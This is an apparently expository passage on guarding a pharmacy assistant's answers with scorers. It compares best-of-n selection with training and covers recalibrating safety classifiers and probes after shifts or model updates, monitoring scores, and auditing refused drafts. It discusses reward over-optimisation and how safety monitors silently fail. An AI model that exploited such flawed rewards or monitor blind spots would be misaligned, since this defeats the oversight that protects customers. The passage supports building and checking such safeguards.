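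In the earlier section on retries, 50 percent of drafts had a q of 0.999, 30 percent had a q of 0.985 and 20 percent had a q of 0.5. The table compares selection with training, using q as the reward and a penalty of 0.05 per draft for computing.

| Method | Drafts per question | Answers with a q of 0.999 | Payoff before computing | Payoff after computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one draft | 1 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
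| Original model, best of three | 3 | 88% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Original model, retry until 0.999 | 2 on average | 100% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Trained model, λ = 0.1 | 1 | 66% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Trained model, λ = 0.01 | 1 | 87% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

With λ = 0.01, one draft from the trained model is about as good as the best of three from the original. Gans calls this amortisation, because training replaces a search that the system would otherwise repeat for every question. The last column leaves out the cost of training. If retries are too slow for customers, training gains about 0.10 per question over best-of-three, so a training run that costs 10,000 units breaks even after about 100,000 questions. The two approaches also work together, and retrying with the trained model would earn 0.89.

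Gans proves that training improves the expected payoff whenever the reward equals the true probability of acceptability and the payoff never falls as q rises. But the proof compares the trained model with the original model used without selection. The table shows that an original model that retries can do better than a trained model that doesn't. The proof therefore supports training a generator over using it unchanged, but it does little to establish whether training is better than selection.

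### What training gives up when the objective changes

His argument for selection is about objectives that change. Suppose the assistant writes detailed and brief answers equally often. Detailed answers score 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.60 for caution, while brief answers score 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.95 for caution. The pharmacy first gives helpfulness 80 percent of the weight, so detailed answers have the higher weighted score, 0.88 to 0.75. After a regulator's warning, it gives caution 70 percent of the weight, and brief answers then score higher, 0.875 to 0.705. The trained model in the table learned from the old weights with λ = 0.02.

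| Average value of the answer | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one draft | 0.815 | 0.790 |
| Original model, best of four | 0.872 | 0.864 |
| Trained model, one draft | 0.880 | 0.705 |
| Trained model, best of four | 0.880 | 0.706 |

Training did slightly better under the old weights. Under the new weights, the trained model did worse than the original model without selection, and best-of-four couldn't help because the trained model writes a brief answer only about once in 670 drafts. Gans calls this loss a capability tax. Larger values of λ reduce it. With λ = 0.1, the trained model still writes brief answers 21 percent of the time, and best-of-four scores 0.81 under the new weights.

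The proof favours selection because it compares the trained model with an ideal system that can choose from every answer the original model could write. A real system has to find the answer by sampling, which takes 1,000 drafts on average if the original model writes it once in 1,000. Gans accepts that training can be better when the system has time for only a few drafts.

If an assistant's policy changes every few months, it seems best to train the model on broad qualities that are unlikely to change, such as following instructions, and to handle the disputed trade-offs when selecting among candidates. The pharmacy can then respond to the regulator by changing two weights.

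### Training doesn't remove the scorer's errors

A flawed reward does damage whether it is used for training or for selection, though a selection rule is quicker to correct. Gans models such a reward as a mixture of q and something irrelevant that raters liked. Suppose the reward is 70 percent q and 30 percent reassuring tone. One kind of draft has a q of 0.99 and a tone score of 0.2, and another has a q of 0.80 and a tone score of 0.9. Their rewards are 0.753 and 0.83, so the worse draft gets the higher reward. If the original model writes both equally often, its average q is 0.895. Training on this reward lowers the average to 0.86 with λ = 0.1 and to 0.80 with λ = 0.02. Best-of-four selection lowers it to 0.81.

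Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with selecting the best candidate. They found that reinforcement learning moved the model further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, for the same gain and for the same amount of over-optimisation. Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the generator directly on people's preferences. The quality of the trained models, judged by GPT-4, followed the same kind of curve that earlier work had found for reinforcement learning, and correcting for the length of answers didn't prevent the decline.

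The ceiling on retries also applies to training. Dorner and colleagues consider training a model with a reward of 1 for drafts the scorer accepts and 0 for the rest, and a penalty for moving away from the original model. They prove that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the ideal trained model writes exactly the drafts that retrying would return. On the hard questions in the first example, 63 percent of this model's answers would be acceptable. Stroebl and colleagues raise a related concern that when developers filter training data with an imperfect verifier, wrong answers that pass become examples to imitate.

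Training the generator on the score also makes the scorer less useful as a filter. Before training, a draft for a hard question had a 0.30 probability of being acceptable, or 0.63 if it scored "high". After ideal training, every draft scores "high", so the score can no longer identify which 63 percent are acceptable. A team that trains its generator on one scorer should therefore use a different one to decide what customers see, preferably one trained on expert labels of the new generator's drafts.

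## Check the scorer after deployment

The pharmacy fitted its calibration and threshold to drafts from before launch. After launch, the mix of good and bad drafts may change, or the pharmacy may replace the language model or revise its policy. The right fix depends on which of these happened.

| What changed | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The labels differ from the scores by the same factor in the odds at every score | Correct the scores, or move the threshold by the same amount |
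| Language model that writes the drafts | The gap between labels and scores varies by score or topic | Recalibrate on the new model's drafts, and retrain if the ranking is worse |
| What counts as acceptable | The scores stay the same, but labels under the new policy contradict them | Relabel and retrain |
| How much harm an error does | Neither the scores nor the labels change | Move the threshold |

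Users who reword their requests after a refusal also shift the traffic towards cases the scorer handles badly. Correcting this usually requires new labels and retraining.

### A new base rate

Suppose unacceptable drafts become twice as common, so the base rate falls from 0.971 to 0.943. The average score falls only to 0.958, because the scorer still assumes the old base rate. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, tested an older algorithm by Saerens and colleagues that estimates the new rate without labels or retraining:

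1. Average the scores on the new traffic to get a first estimate of the base rate.
2. Correct every original score to that base rate with the log-odds formula.
3. Average the corrected scores to get a better estimate, and repeat until it stops changing.

In the example, the estimate settles at 0.943 with enough traffic. The algorithm requires calibrated scores and assumes that bad drafts look the same as before. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that the best correction for a new base rate is ordinary recalibration followed by the base-rate adjustment, so a team with an overconfident scorer should recalibrate it first.

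The pharmacy could instead keep the old scores and raise the threshold from 0.98 to about 0.990. Correcting the scores is safer if the system also uses them to decide when to review or retry an output, because those thresholds then stay correct too.

### A revised policy

Suppose the pharmacy decides that every answer about ibuprofen must include a warning for customers with high blood pressure. Two drafts score 0.99 under the old policy, but only one contains the warning. Under the new policy, the draft with the warning still has a q of about 0.99, while the other has a q of zero. No threshold can separate them, because they have the same score.

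Recalibration has the same limitation. If 60 percent of the ibuprofen drafts scored at 0.99 contain the warning, recalibration gives all of them a score of about 0.59, and the system refuses the good ones too. The scorer has to learn to detect the warning, which requires relabelling old drafts under the new policy and retraining. Until then, the pharmacy can send all ibuprofen answers to a pharmacist.

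### What the scores reveal without labels

Labels take time to collect, but scores can be monitored without them. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier sample and raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is too big. Across four classifiers and five kinds of change, the monitor detected 87 percent of the changes, with an average delay of about 40 prompts for the 100-score window.

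These changes were easy to detect because the reference sample was harmless and most of the new prompts were harmful. Leong notes that the test measured a change in the scores, not a loss of accuracy. False alarms became 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic unless the alarm was tuned to that traffic.

The pharmacy's problem is harder to detect because the largest gap between the old and new score distributions is only 0.024 when bad drafts become twice as common. Two samples of 100 scores often differ by more than 0.05 by chance, so the team would need a few thousand scores to detect the change. Comparing scores can't detect a policy revision, because the revision doesn't change them.

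The team should also count missing scores. In Leong's tests, three reasoning models used as monitors returned no valid scores in 100 attempts when they had only 16 tokens to respond. Software that replaces an empty response with a default score would hide this failure. OpenAI's moderation results can also contain an error instead of scores, so the system needs a rule for that case, such as withholding the draft.

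### When the monitored model is replaced

A scorer that reads text can still score a new model's drafts, but it may be less accurate on them. *Shift Happens* (2021) makes the general point that a change in the inputs can hurt an imperfect classifier even if the correct probability for each input stays the same. The earlier WildGuard results are consistent with this, since its calibration error varied widely depending on which model wrote the response.

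Probes are more vulnerable to model updates, because an update directly changes the activations they take as input. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model without changing the probe or threshold, using 16 pairs of public checkpoints.

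In the worst case, moving from the base version of Mistral 7B to its instruction-tuned version raised the share of harmless prompts flagged from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while the AUC fell by less than 0.006. Moving from one instruction-tuned version of Mistral to the next instead lowered the share of harmful prompts detected from 74 to 37 percent, again with almost no change in AUC.

The damage was much more common in the first set of updates, most of which turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one. In that set, the rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests. In the second set, which mostly compared models that were already instruction-tuned, the rate doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. But the two sets also used different prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

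A good AUC after an update doesn't justify keeping the old threshold. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, a rule based on AUC caught only 2 percent of the cases in which the probe's false-positive rate had doubled or halved. Counting how many stored harmless prompts the probe flagged after the update caught 94 percent of them.

Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to about 1 percent in all nine tests of the first set, but it didn't always restore detection. In the worst case, the probe caught 71.3 percent of harmful prompts before the update and 62.6 percent after the reset. A team should therefore also check detection on labelled harmful examples, and retrain the probe if detection has fallen.

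Shire and Kim measured error rates but did not check whether the scores were accurate as probabilities. Resetting the cutoff can keep the refusal rate for good drafts constant while q at the new cutoff drifts away from 0.98. The pharmacy needs labels on both good and bad drafts to recalibrate.

There is less direct evidence on probability calibration. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated model updates by perturbing the embeddings used by a toxicity classifier. The classifier's expected calibration error rose from 1.2 to 22.6 percent, although a figure in the paper gives 6.1 to 26.9 percent. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, while its accuracy dropped to about one half. They recommend retraining the classifier for every model version. But the perturbations also destroyed the ranking, which barely changed under the real updates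 that Shire and Kim studied, so the simulation probably overstates the damage from a typical update.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a scorer that judges whether answers are correct. On 25,600 answers from a small Qwen model as it changed during reinforcement learning, the scorer's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge. Neither was calibrated on that model's answers. An error of 0.074 may be fine for a training reward, but it is too large for the pharmacy near a threshold of 0.98.

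A better representation can help a probe keep working after the language model is replaced. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) describe each text by its distances, measured inside the model, from a fixed set of example texts. Probes built this way kept on average at least 85 percent of their above-chance AUC when moved to another model. Some transfers still failed, and because AUC measures only ranking, the threshold would need checking even after a successful transfer.

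The safest approach is to run the new model alongside the old one before switching. The new model drafts answers to real questions without showing them to users, and a pharmacist labels a sample of the drafts for recalibrating the scorer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) similarly calibrates a scorer of reasoning steps for each language model, using that model's own outputs. If the recalibrated scorer's payoff on the new drafts is nearly as high as the old payoff, the scorer doesn't need retraining.

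### Refused drafts have no labels

Customers complain about bad answers they receive, but nobody reports an answer that the system refused to show. At τ = 0.98, 99.7 percent of the drafts that the pharmacy shows are acceptable. If we also count the 740 good drafts it refuses as errors, only 92.3 percent of its decisions are right. Raising the threshold to 0.995 increases the share of shown drafts that are acceptable to 99.9 percent, but the system then refuses 28 percent of good drafts.

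The missing labels can also make a mistake permanent. If the scorer gives 0.90 to a group of Spanish drafts that are nearly all acceptable, the system refuses every one. A team that retrains only on shown drafts will never get the labels that would reveal the mistake.

To get labels for refused drafts, it is better to store them and have a pharmacist label a random sample than to show a few to customers. Each draft shown with a score of 0.50 would lose the pharmacy 24 units on average. The sample should cover every score range, and the team has to record each draft's chance of selection.

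The team then weights each label by one divided by the draft's chance of selection. A draft with a 1 percent chance has a weight of 100 if selected and 0 if not, so it counts once on average. This makes the estimated totals right on average even though the team samples some drafts much more heavily than others.

Suppose the system handles 100,000 drafts with the same mix of scores as before, and the pharmacist labels 1 percent of the shown drafts and 20 percent of the refused ones.

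| | Shown | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Labels | 900 | 2,000 |
| Weight per label | 100 | 5 |
| Unacceptable drafts in the sample | 3 | 520 |
| Estimated unacceptable drafts | 300 | 2,600 |
| 95 percent interval | 62 to 870 | 2,430 to 2,770 |

The estimated share of unacceptable drafts is 2,900 in 100,000, or 2.9 percent. Without the weights, the estimate would be 523 in 2,900, or 18 percent, because refused drafts make up most of the sample.

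The audit measures needless refusals precisely. The system refused an estimated 7,400 of 97,100 acceptable drafts, or 7.6 percent, with an interval of about 7.4 to 7.8 percent. The estimate of harm is much less precise because it depends on only three bad drafts. The system shows an estimated 10.3 percent of unacceptable drafts, but the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 25 percent. The payoff could be anywhere from 46,000 to 87,000.

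Labeling more of the shown drafts would help most. With the same 2,900 labels, the pharmacist could check 2,400 shown drafts and 500 refused ones. The standard error of the estimated number of bad answers shown would fall from about 160 to 100, while the margin on the refusal rate would widen only from 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. The team should also label extra drafts near the threshold, because a 1 percent sample includes only 200 drafts at 0.99.

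### When the interface hides the score

Some services return only a decision, so the team can't compare scores with labels. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) shows that a team that can choose the threshold can still evaluate such a scorer. The team queries the scorer once per labelled draft to learn whether the score is at least t.

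Their method for proper losses works because each such loss is a weighted total of the penalties for wrong decisions over all thresholds. To estimate the Brier score, the team picks a threshold T uniformly at random between 0 and 1 for each draft. It records 2(1 − T) if the draft is acceptable but scores below T, 2T if the draft is unacceptable but scores at least T, and 0 otherwise. The average is an unbiased estimate of the Brier score. For example, an acceptable draft that scores 0.9 has an expected value of 0.01, which equals its squared error, (1 − 0.9)².

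Random thresholds add noise. For the Brier score, the added variance is at most 1/3 per draft. It is much smaller with the pharmacy's mix of calibrated scores, and the team needs about 1.6 times as many labels for the same precision. For log loss, the team needs about eight times as many because a few drafts produce very large values. Plaud and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing thresholds near 0 and 1 more often and adjusting the weights to match.

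Calibration error is harder to estimate, because finding the drafts in one score bin requires queries at both edges of the bin. Plaud and colleagues use different drafts for each edge. Their bound on the mean squared error shrinks as N^(−2/5), where N is the number of labels, but as N^(−2/3) when the scores are visible. Reducing the bound by a factor of ten therefore takes about 316 times as many labels, rather than about 32 times as many with visible scores.

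If the scorer is a language model that answers "acceptable" or "unacceptable", a team can set the threshold with an API option that adds a constant to a token's logit. Subtracting 3.89 from the logit of "acceptable" makes the model output that word only when q is at least 0.98. In tests on four open models, Plaud and colleagues fitted a temperature using one query with an adjusted logit per example, and got over 98 percent of the improvement that ordinary temperature scaling gives.

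Many services don't offer this option. If a service has one fixed threshold, the team can measure error rates at that threshold but not the calibration of the hidden scores.

### Keep a record of every threshold change

A threshold of 0.995 means little to a reviewer who doesn't know which scorer it applies to or why somebody chose it. For the earlier example, in which the pharmacy raises its threshold after a regulator's warning, the record could look like this:

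| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Threshold raised from 0.98 to 0.995, with the date and the person who approved it |
| Versions | Scorer, recalibration formula, language model and written policy |
| Calibration data | Dates, sampling chances, who labelled the drafts, and how many drafts each score range contains |
| Costs | Bad answer raised from 49 to 199 units; needless refusal unchanged at 1 |
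| Bad answers among shown drafts | 27 of 9,000 at the old threshold; 7 of 7,000 at the new one |
| Needless refusals among good drafts | 740 of 9,713 at the old threshold; 2,720 of 9,713 at the new one |
| Payoff at the new costs | 3,600 at the old threshold; 5,600 at the new one |

A reviewer can check that 199/200 is 0.995 and see that the change comes from a new estimate of harm rather than a fault in the scorer. Someone who thinks 199 is too high can dispute that number. The record should also give intervals for the error rates, since seven bad answers are too few to measure a rate precisely.

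Evaluation results go out of date. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* states that its evaluations date from the model's release on 26 September 2024 and don't cover later datasets or models. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, so a team that requests the "latest" version may not notice when its scorer changes. Rescoring a fixed set of drafts every week would reveal most such changes. To do this, the team has to keep the prompts and drafts as well as the old scores, with suitable protection for customers' medical details.
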